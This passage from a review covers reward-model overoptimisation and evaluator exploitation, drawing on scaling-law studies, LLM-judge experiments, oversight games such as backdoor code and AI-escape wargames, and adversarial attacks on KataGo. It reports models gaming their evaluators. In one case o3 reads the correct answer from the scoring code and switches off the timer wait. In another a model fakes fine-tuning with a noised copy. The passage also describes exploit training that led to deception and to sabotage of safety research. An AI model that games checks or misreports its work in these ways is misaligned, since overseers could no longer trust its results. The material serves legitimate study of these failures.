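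Gao and colleagues also held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the size of the proxy. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant and $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore gave about the same initial benefit, but gold reward started to decline only after more optimisation.

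Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger proxies did not need substantially less data to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues said this contradicted some other internal findings, but in the version published in 2023 they say only that it may be an artefact of their setup.

They found no clean law for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as

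$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further search cannot raise the ceiling, because the data contain no more information about which answers are good. The formula doesn't imply that gold reward must then fall. That depends on how the proxy behaves beyond what its data support.

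Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on $M$ = 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest average gold reward at any batch size. The results fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, which rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The same 4-billion-parameter policy wrote all the answers, so this work extends Gao and colleagues' findings on search and evaluators but doesn't test their findings on policy size.

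### Making the policy larger

To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same, although they had expected the larger policy to overoptimise substantially faster. In best-of-n sampling, they calculated the divergence from n alone, so both policies also peaked at almost the same number of draws. In reinforcement learning, the larger policy had moved less far from its starting point after the same number of steps.

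The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, which is larger than one of the policies and smaller than the other. If parameter count is even a rough guide to ability, the smaller policy was less able than its evaluator and the larger one was more able, yet overoptimisation hardly differed between them. This counts against the idea that exploitation begins when the agent becomes more able than its evaluator, although two policy sizes are far too few to settle the matter.

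Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may simply imitate the human demonstrations more accurately than a smaller policy trained on the same data. If so, the two policies may produce the answers that the proxy overrates about equally often, and a search would need about the same number of draws from either policy to find them.

In the forum post, leogao called the evidence on policy size "very preliminary". Gao and colleagues say that their models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy, and that their scaling laws may not hold for models that are. Their result therefore covers search with larger policies, but not evaluator modelling.

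### Larger controllers that found worse solutions

Pan and colleagues worked with simulated control tasks instead of text. Their agents managed traffic, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a hand-written proxy reward and scored it separately on the true reward. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

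In one task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true objective includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway kept their speed and the average speed went up. The average commute got much longer, though, because the stopped car never arrived.

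The nine pairs of proxy and true reward gave mixed results:

| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed, not short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
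| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Rewards low health risk, not low cost | Yes | No |

Larger networks did worse on the true reward in five of nine cases. In four of those five, true reward dropped sharply at some network size, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these changes *phase transitions* and warn that a developer who extrapolates from smaller agents could miss them.

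The insulin case is a borderline example of evaluator exploitation because the proxy measured something worthwhile, the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but left out cost. Larger networks reduced that risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. By contrast, in the Riverraid task with a penalty for shooting, larger networks usually flew better and also earned more true reward.

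### What "optimization power" combines

Pan and colleagues define "optimization power" as the range of policies that an agent can effectively search. They treat network size, training steps, the precision of actions and the quality of observations as ways of increasing it, but these don't always have the same effect. In the Riverraid task whose proxy reward gives smooth movement too little weight, larger networks caused no misalignment. But when an agent was trained for longer on the same task, true reward rose at first and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. Testing only network size would have made this proxy look safe.

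When agents could act more precisely in the traffic task, or when infection testing was more frequent in the epidemic task, true reward fell but proxy reward stayed about the same. The drop in true reward therefore doesn't look like the result of a stronger search for proxy reward.

### Representing an exploit and reaching it

A policy can *represent* an exploit if some setting of its parameters would produce it, and training *reaches* the exploit if it arrives at such a setting. A larger network can represent more behaviours, possibly including new exploits. It can also change which behaviours training reaches among those a smaller network could already represent.

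This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. The language models that Gao and colleagues used could already write overrated answers before any optimisation, so making such a model five times larger adds few exploits that the smaller one could not have written. Some of the control networks that Pan and colleagues trained were tiny. For the merging task, the policy they used as a trusted example of acceptable behaviour had one hidden layer of four units. A network that small may be unable to represent a strategy that depends on the positions and speeds of several cars, so adding units can make a new kind of exploit available all at once.

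But Pan and colleagues did not show that the small networks lacked the capacity for the exploits. Keeping a car on the ramp takes little more than a constant command to brake, which even four units should be able to produce. The small networks may have been able to represent the exploit, but training may not have found it. An experimenter could test this by training a small network to copy a large one's behaviour. If the copy also earned the high proxy reward, that would show that a small network can represent the exploit.

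The two studies also compared sizes differently. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from their starting points, whereas Pan and colleagues compared agents after training. A larger agent could do the same damage per nat of distance and still end up worse because it had moved further, so both results can be right.

### When the policy is its own reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found an effect in the opposite direction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They studied methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The best known of these, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), uses the tilting formula in reverse. If an optimised policy is its starting policy reweighted by reward, then the ratio of the two policies determines a reward,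 so training can fit that ratio to the preferences.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one in the dataset. It rose and then fell as they allowed more KL divergence, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Under all three methods, the smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and overoptimised almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimisation, and with one method its gold reward declined little or not at all.

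Rafailov and colleagues also found that the length of an answer predicted the model's implicit reward for it much better in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the larger ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity falls back on simple features such as length. The essay grader that overrates long essays would be an example.

In these methods the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network, so enlarging the policy also enlarges the evaluator. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the policy, since it might come entirely from the larger evaluator, as it did when Gao and colleagues enlarged their proxies.

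Methods such as DPO can also go wrong without sampling or scoring any new answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which are equally likely before training. The data contain two judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. DPO fits these data as well as possible whenever the first two answers are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated, and gives the other two equally rarely. This failure is possible because the preference data don't rule out the second policy, and search pressure plays no part in it.

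### The same policies under two kinds of judge

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used separate models as policy and judge and varied the size of each. The policies, which wrote stories, had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 14 billion. *Answer-only* judges named the better of two stories immediately, while *thinking* judges wrote out their reasoning first. The policies trained on the judges' choices between pairs of newly written stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold reward as an Elo rating, a single number calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons.

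With a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, larger policies earned higher gold ratings. With a thinking judge of the same size, the largest policy again had the highest peak, but its ratings began to decline much earlier than those of the smaller policies. Gold ratings peaked near training step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, near step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and at about step 460, close to the end of the run, for the two smallest.

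This is some evidence that larger policies can exploit a judge sooner. Raychev and colleagues mention that possibility but say their data don't identify a mechanism. They compared the runs by training step, so the largest policy may just have changed more per step. If so, the result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that policies of different sizes peak at about the same KL divergence.

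The choice of judge also had a large effect. Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but answer-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues used different training methods for the two kinds of judge, so the written reasoning may not be the cause of this difference. In a separate experiment, a thinking judge that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that agreed 82.3% of the time. A judge's accuracy before optimisation was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the policy it would produce.

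The gold ratings are also open to doubt. With a policy and an answer-only judge of 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak had the same opening line. When Raychev and colleagues showed 80 pairs of stories to a different model, it preferred the answer-only side in 42, close to chance. The answer-only judges' advantage may come partly from sharing preferences with the gold judge, which was also an answer-only model from the same family.

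Judges larger than the policy were still useful, at least by the same gold ratings, but the largest judge was not always the best. With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, the best answer-only judge was the largest, at 14 billion. Among thinking judges, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion. The experiment covered only some combinations of policy and judge, and separating the effect of the capability gap from that of the judge's own errors requires testing more of them.

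### What a difference in policy size can identify

A larger policy may produce a given exploit more often at the start because it knows more tricks, or less often because it is better at the task. An experimenter can't tell which case applies from parameter count alone. Suppose a small policy writes an overrated answer once in a hundred attempts and a large one does so once in a thousand. Search then needs about ten times as many draws to find the exploit with the large policy, even if the large policy could describe the loophole better. If the rates were swapped, search would find the exploit sooner with the large policy.

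Before optimisation, an experimenter could draw 10,000 outputs from each starting policy and compare the rates of a known exploit. If policies of different sizes start with the same rate and then exploit the evaluator equally soon, size has no effect beyond its effect on the starting rate. If the larger policy still exploits the evaluator sooner, it may learn more from each rewarded example, or it may be predicting what the evaluator will accept. Distinguishing these explanations requires a further experiment that changes the policy's information about the evaluator while keeping its size fixed.

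None of these studies measured evaluator modelling. The smallest control networks almost certainly had no model of the person who wrote their reward, and Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. The studies show that overoptimisation can occur without a model of the evaluator, but they cannot show how much worse it gets when a policy has one, which is more likely in larger language models.

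## Whether the capability gap or the evaluator's own errors set the pace

Policy size alone doesn't determine how soon exploitation starts, but the difference in ability between policy and evaluator might. Haosen Wang calls this the *gap account*: the more capable the policy is relative to its evaluator, the sooner exploitation starts. The rival *judge account* attributes the pace to the evaluator's own errors, so an evaluator that often mistakes bad outputs for good ones fails early even against a weak policy.

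If the capability gap sets the pace of exploitation, developers have to improve the evaluator whenever they improve the policy, but they are fairly safe while the evaluator is more capable than the policy. If the evaluator's own errors set the pace, the policy may exploit even a more capable evaluator, though a sufficiently accurate one could stay reliable across several generations of policy.

Most experiments fit both accounts, because changing the evaluator also changes the gap. For example, Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models failed after less optimisation, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that weakening a judge sped up exploitation. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter has to pair each of several policies with each of several judges, so that some pairs have a similar gap but different judges.

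### Oversight as a game between unequal players

The best case for the gap account comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an attacker, and give each player an Elo rating for its role. The chance that the overseer wins depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_A-E_O)/400}},$$

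where $E_O$ is the overseer's rating and $E_A$ the attacker's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and an overseer 400 points behind has a 9% chance.

Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to general ability, which they measure by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expect three stages. At first, a model has too little general ability to play the game at all, so a small gain makes no difference. Above that level, its rating in the game rises linearly with general ability. Once it plays perfectly, further gains make no difference.

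Language models played four games against each other. The last column of the table shows how often oversight is estimated to succeed if the overseer starts 400 points of general ability behind the attacker. The estimates are for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, with the number of links chosen to give the best odds of success.

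| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of a stronger attacker | Effect of a stronger overseer | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | Wins more | Wins more, with a steeper rise | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side after two models argue | Almost none | Wins more | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | Wins much more | Wins slightly more | 10.0% |
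| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Almost none | Wins more | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is hardly better than the others in the table, since a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time.

These success rates look like strong support for the gap account, but the middle columns complicate it. Suppose the overseer's rating rises by $m_O$ points for each point of its general ability $g_O$, and the attacker's by $m_A$ for each point of $g_A$. Then

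$$E_O-E_A = c + m_O\,g_O - m_A\,g_A,$$

where $c$ depends on which role the game favours. If $m_O$ and $m_A$ are equal, the outcome depends only on the gap $g_O-g_A$. If $m_A$ is zero, the attacker's ability drops out, and only the overseer's matters. Take an even game in which $m_O$ is 0.5 and $m_A$ is zero, and raise both players' general ability by 200 points. The gap hasn't changed, but the overseer's chance of winning goes from 50% to 64%.

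In Debate and Wargames, $m_A$ was close to zero. This is unsurprising in Debate, because stronger debaters argue better for both the true side and the false one. In Wargames it was unexpected, so Engels and colleagues tried changing the rules to give stronger attackers an advantage, with little effect. Attackers did benefit from general ability in Backdoor Code, but mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer. The advantage therefore came from programming skill, which is domain knowledge, rather than from skill at deceiving the overseer.

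Mafia fits the gap account best, since both sides' ratings rose with general ability, but even there the overseer's rose more steeply. In all four games, Engels and colleagues only prompted the attackers to attack and did not train them against the overseer, so the results provide little evidence about search pressure.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang's experiment does train policies against their judges. The two policies have 0.5 billion (0.5B) and 1.5B parameters. After brief training on worked solutions to grade-school maths problems, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 test problems and the larger solved 61%. Wang then trained them by reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, against judges of 0.6B to 8B parameters from several model families. Each judge was given a problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer. The reward depended on how much more likely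 the judge was to reply "Yes" than "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The judges were frozen, meaning they did not change during training.

Before training, Wang set a threshold for each pairing so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers, and measured the share of wrong answers that it accepted, $F_0$. If that share later rises to $F$, the *fooled fraction* is

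$$h=\frac{F-F_0}{1-F_0}.$$

The fooled fraction $h$ is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. The 3B judge initially accepted 26.5% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers and later about 86%, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.8. Wang defines *onset* as the first training step at which $h$ reaches a threshold, either 0.3 or 0.5, in two consecutive five-step windows. The *plateau*, which measures depth, is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

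Wang measures how good a judge is by its *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Wang computes the AUC on the policy's own answers before reinforcement learning. The capability gap is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. This comparison is rough because telling good answers from bad ones is a different skill from solving problems, but Wang had recorded how well only two of the judges solve problems.

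In nearly all of the pairings the judge was the larger model, so a bigger gap means that the judge was *further ahead*, and the gap account predicts that the policy will need *longer* to fool it. Before running the relevant pairings, Wang picked out two comparisons in which the gap and the judge's quality pointed in opposite directions. This is the clearer one:

| | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 1.5B policy, 7B judge |
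|---|---|---|
| Size of judge relative to policy | 6.3 times | 4.9 times |
| Policy's accuracy | 33% | 61% |
| Judge's AUC | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Judge's lead (difference in log-odds) | 2.40 | 1.49 |
| Steps until h reached 0.3 | 17 | 45 |
| Steps until h reached 0.5 | 26 | 90 |
| Plateau | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The 3B judge was further ahead of its policy than the 7B judge was, by either measure of the gap. Yet the 0.5B policy fooled the 3B judge 2.6 times sooner than the 7B judge was fooled at the lower threshold, and 3.5 times sooner at the higher one. The 3B judge also eventually accepted a much larger share of wrong answers. The results are similar when measured in KL divergence instead of training steps. Exploitation began after 5 to 7 nats with the 3B judge and 13 to 16 with the 7B judge, though only two of the four runs with the 7B judge had the necessary measurements. In the other comparison,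 a 1.5B judge had a bigger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 3B judge had over the 1.5B policy, but it was fooled 1.6 to 1.9 times sooner.

The gap account also predicts that the larger policy will fool any given judge sooner, because it is closer to the judge in capability. Wang tried both policies against four judges. At the lower threshold, the larger policy took longer than the smaller one to fool three of the judges and about as long to fool the fourth. At the higher threshold, the larger policy fooled the 7B judge in about half the time. But the 7B judge's fooled fraction settled just below that threshold, so whether and when a run crossed it was partly luck.

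### How much of this is the judge's accuracy

Across all twelve pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to have lower plateaus (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between plateau and capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. Neither the gap nor the AUC had a correlation with onset that Wang could distinguish from zero.

Although this result seems to favor the judge account on depth, Wang could not formally show that AUC predicts the plateau better than the gap does. This is partly because the gap is defined as the log-odds of the AUC minus a constant for each policy. With only two policies, AUC and the gap are nearly the same predictor. The twelve pairings also share policies and judges, so they provide less information than twelve independent experiments would.

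AUC does not fully describe a judge. An 8B Llama judge and the 3B Qwen judge had almost the same AUC on the 0.5B policy's answers, but their plateaus were 0.67 and 0.82. Parameter count is no better at predicting the plateau. Three judges of 7B or 8B from different families had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same policy. The plateau seems to depend on which wrong answers a judge accepts and how easily training can lead the policy to them.

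The judge's errors also depend on the policy. In Wang's figures, each of the four judges used with both policies had a lower AUC on the 1.5B policy's answers than on the 0.5B policy's. The 3B judge's AUC, for example, fell from 0.844 to 0.808, and the share of wrong answers it accepted before reinforcement learning rose from 26.5% to 35.9%. Presumably a better policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot. So even if the judge's errors set the pace of exploitation, the policy's ability still matters, because it may help determine the judge's error rate before any optimisation begins.

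### What the policies learned

The judges accepted more answers while the policies barely improved. For example, the 3B judge's acceptance rate for the 0.5B policy's test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. No pairing gained more than four percentage points of accuracy on average at any stage. Accuracy fell most for the 0.5B policy under a 1B judge, from 33% to 2%.

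To check that the training recipe could improve accuracy at all, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its earlier failure to improve was due to the judges. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy may be due to the recipe or the policy's size.

In one answer that fooled the 7B judge, the policy had to total three children's drawings. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly works out 5, 8 and 28, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. Nothing in the answer flatters or distracts the judge. Most errors in a sample of 220 fooled answers were similarly ordinary: 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. The fooled answers weren't unusually long. It looks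 as though reinforcement learning favoured whichever mistakes the judge tended to miss, which requires no model of the judge.

The experiment barely tests a policy that is ahead of its judge, the case that most worries people who hold the gap account. Wang included one judge smaller than its policy, a 0.6B model paired with the 1.5B policy. It lasted 18 steps, while a 1.5B judge lasted 17 against the same policy, so there was no sign of a gap effect. But the 0.6B judge came from a newer model family and solved 58.5% of the problems, compared with the policy's 61%, so it was not clearly weaker. Both judges also ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, which left no room for a difference in the depth of exploitation.

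Wang's single-author preprint covers one kind of maths problem, with two to four runs per pairing and judges that answered without reasoning first. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction. Wang specified the two comparisons in advance, but only as descriptive contrasts at the higher threshold. The comparisons are good evidence that a bigger lead for the judge doesn't reliably delay exploitation, but much weaker evidence that the gap never matters.

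### A judge that could have solved the problem

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used the same maths problems but made one 4B model both policy and judge. The model wrote four answers to each problem, judged them without seeing the correct answer, and then trained on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. It had to write its answers without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

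After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The original model also accepted far more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones, so the judge hadn't merely become more lenient. The accepted wrong answers were neatly laid out and shorter on average than before, and they contained arithmetic mistakes. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate did not inflate this way.

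The policy was much less accurate than its judge here, even though they were the same model. The judge solved 93% of the problems when allowed to work them out itself, but it accepted about nine in ten wrong answers from a policy that was right one time in five.

Zhou then changed how the judge worked without changing its ability. When told to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers in a smaller test set. Making it write down its own answer before comparing reduced this to 1.2%. A judge that first answers independently and then accepts only an exact match will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the policy, so its error rate can't exceed its own failure rate at solving. Both models' size and knowledge stayed the same, so a capability gap can't explain the sixtyfold difference in errors.

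The judge's ability still limits how well this procedure works. Zhou used a judge to pick the best of 16 programs on programming problems. Having the judge commit to its own solution first helped an 8B judge but slightly hurt a 1.7B one, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong.

A simple identity also explains why a better policy may exploit its judge *less* often. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $F$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $M$ the share of correct ones that it rejects. The judge overestimates the policy's accuracy by

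$$(1-a)F - aM,$$

which can never exceed $1-a$. A policy that is right 20% of the time can be overrated by at most 80 points, and Zhou measured 73.5. When the 4B model reasoned before answering, its accuracy was about 84%, so the ceiling was about 16 points, and the measured overestimate was 8.6. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that case. Domain knowledge lowered the frequency of exploitation by leaving fewer wrong answers to accept, while depth remained considerable.

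Using a larger or unrelated judge didn't solve the problem. A 14B model from the same family accepted 77% of the trained 4B policy's wrong answers, up from 57% before training, and a 12B model from another family accepted 92%, up from 76%. Neither model was used in training, so the policy had found errors that other judges share. Wang found less transfer between judges. Answers that fooled the 1.5B judge hardly fooled a 3B judge from another family, though answers that fooled the 3B and 7B judges partly fooled that outside judge too.

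Exploitation also wasn't inevitable. When Zhou repeated the procedure with a 12B model from another family, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and therefore in the answers the model happened to produce.

### The weak player that beat a superhuman one

Wang and Zhou both used small models, so a highly capable evaluator might still be safe from exploitation. Go offers a more extreme test, because the open-source program KataGo plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although the opponent loses to human amateurs.

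The Go program KataGo has to evaluate positions to choose its moves, and the opponent wins by steering the game into positions that KataGo evaluates wrongly. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. The opponent's wins are real under the rules of Go, so this is not itself a case of evaluator exploitation.

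Search helped the opponent a lot. It began with random weights and trained against frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions, then stronger ones that looked further ahead. Training took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent also looked ahead during games, examining 600 positions per move. KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move in the games behind the 97% figure. The opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

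It also had *gray-box access*, meaning it could run KataGo's neural network on any position and see the output, but couldn't see the network's weights. When looking ahead, it used this access to predict KataGo's replies. Better prediction greatly helped an earlier opponent, which tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. Against a version of KataGo that looked slightly ahead, that opponent won 15% of games when it assumed KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and 88% when it simulated KataGo's look-ahead as well. The more exact simulation didn't help the ring attack in the range that Wang, Gleave and colleagues had the compute to test.

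So the opponent combined heavy search with a narrow form of evaluator modelling, and this was enough without general skill at Go. If we defend the gap account by counting the opponent as more capable than KataGo because it beats KataGo, then "more capable than the evaluator" just means "able to fool the evaluator", which can't explain why the opponent succeeds. Elo ratings don't solve this, because the opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the opponent, and no single rating per player can represent that cycle.

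### Attempts to harden Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original opponent soon stopped winning. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained that opponent against the hardened versions of KataGo for about half its original training time, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move with a variation on the same attack.

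Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, including the developers' own approach, which by then included many more ring positions. According to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary, a newly trained attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and in 27% when it searched 65,536. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The developers added examples of both attacks to the training games, but a further attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move.

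For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing, won 81% of its games against KataGo at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The last attacker in the series, trained with about 26% as much computing as the defender, won 42% even at 65,536.

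The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a *vision transformer*, in case the weakness came from the network's design. The new program, which the project's site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes as "just shy of superhuman", lost 78% of games to an attacker trained against it.

Hardening made attacks more difficult, and Tseng and colleagues found that any fixed attack was easy to block. But they couldn't remove the whole family of errors, even though a human beginner can learn to avoid the ring trap from a short explanation. They think a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap, and later versions of KataGo may be more robust than the newest one they tested, which is from May 2024. Even so, these results count against the hope that an evaluator will become safe simply by becoming very good on average, because KataGo was superhuman throughout and its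 remaining errors still decided the games.

The ring attack was also easy to pass on. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among Wang, Gleave and colleagues, studied records of the adversarial program's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance. Pelrine couldn't query the bot's network, and didn't need to play thousands of games to find a weakness because the program had already found one simple enough for a person to learn.

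## What knowledge adds: the task, the loophole and the scoring code

Pelrine beat KataGo by using a weakness that another program had already found. A policy can get a similar head start from a description of a loophole or from the code that computes its score. Skill at the task matters too, since Pelrine had to play well enough to exploit the weakness.

These kinds of knowledge have different effects on $p$, the chance that any one output is an exploit. A description of the loophole can raise $p$ directly. Scoring code raises $p$ only if the code has a flaw that the policy notices. Domain knowledge can raise or lower $p$, because it helps a policy write exploits but also honest solutions, which take the place of exploits.

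### Domain knowledge helps with exploits and with honest work

Some exploits take a lot of technical skill. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, describes one by OpenAI's o3. METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code worked out the correct answer, ran o3's program, compared the results and measured the time. o3's program searched the running scoring code for the correct answer and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also switched off the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish. A model that knew little about Python or graphics processors could not have written this, but the same knowledge is useful for writing a fast program honestly.

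How much skill an exploit takes depends on the loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in tasks that a model could win or lose, and compared win rates with and without them. Models that read a planted solution file reliably won more often. Logical bugs helped in only some environments, and models did not always find a way to use a bug to win. Domain knowledge therefore matters more for exploiting bugs than for using leaked answers.

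Domain knowledge also affects how strongly training reinforces an exploit once the policy has produced one. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a passing answer earns one point, a failing one earns nothing, and one of 16 answers passes through an exploit. If the other 15 fail, the average is 0.06 and the exploit scores 0.94 above it. If 12 honest answers also pass, the average is 0.81 and the exploit scores only 0.19 above it. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems that the policy can't solve.

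Some evidence suggests that released models also turn to exploits when honest work fails. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that in a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, models that did not exploit the standard tasks sometimes exploited harder versions. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 forum post, describes a case in which METR asked a model to speed up a script for fine-tuning another model. After several failed attempts, the model made the script copy a finished model and add random noise to make it look fine-tuned. The post does not report how often exploits follow such failures.

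### Training on documents about exploitation

In early 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model exploits its evaluators more after training on documents about that behaviour (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). They used a language model to write two sets of fictional documents. One described Anthropic's model Claude as exploiting its reward whenever it could, and the other described Claude as never doing so. The documents discussed exploitation but did not demonstrate it.

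Hu and colleagues then trained several models further on one set or the other and tested them on requests that invited mild exploitation, such as a glowing review of a phone with known faults. The largest model exploited 4.7% of these tasks before the extra training, 9.1% after the documents about an exploitative Claude, and 3.5% after the documents about an honest one. The corresponding rates for Haiku, a smaller model, were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. In another model, the documents about an exploitative Claude did not raise the rate.

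Both sets of documents used reward-hacking terms about equally often, so exposure to the topic doesn't explain why one raised the rate and the other lowered it. But the documents about an exploitative Claude also claimed that Anthropic's training environments were vulnerable and that exploitation was the most efficient way to earn reward, while the other set claimed the opposite. The models may have imitated the character in the documents or come to expect that exploits would work. They probably didn't learn a technique, because exaggerating a phone's merits doesn't require one.

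The effect mostly faded when Hu and colleagues added more realistic training afterwards, though some much smaller differences in exploitation and flattery remained.

### Hints about specific exploits

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and other researchers at Anthropic gave a model more specific knowledge by describing exploits in synthetic documents or in hints in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked. The model learned to use them, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving people and sabotaging safety research. Researchers call such a spread from one narrow habit *emergent misalignment*.

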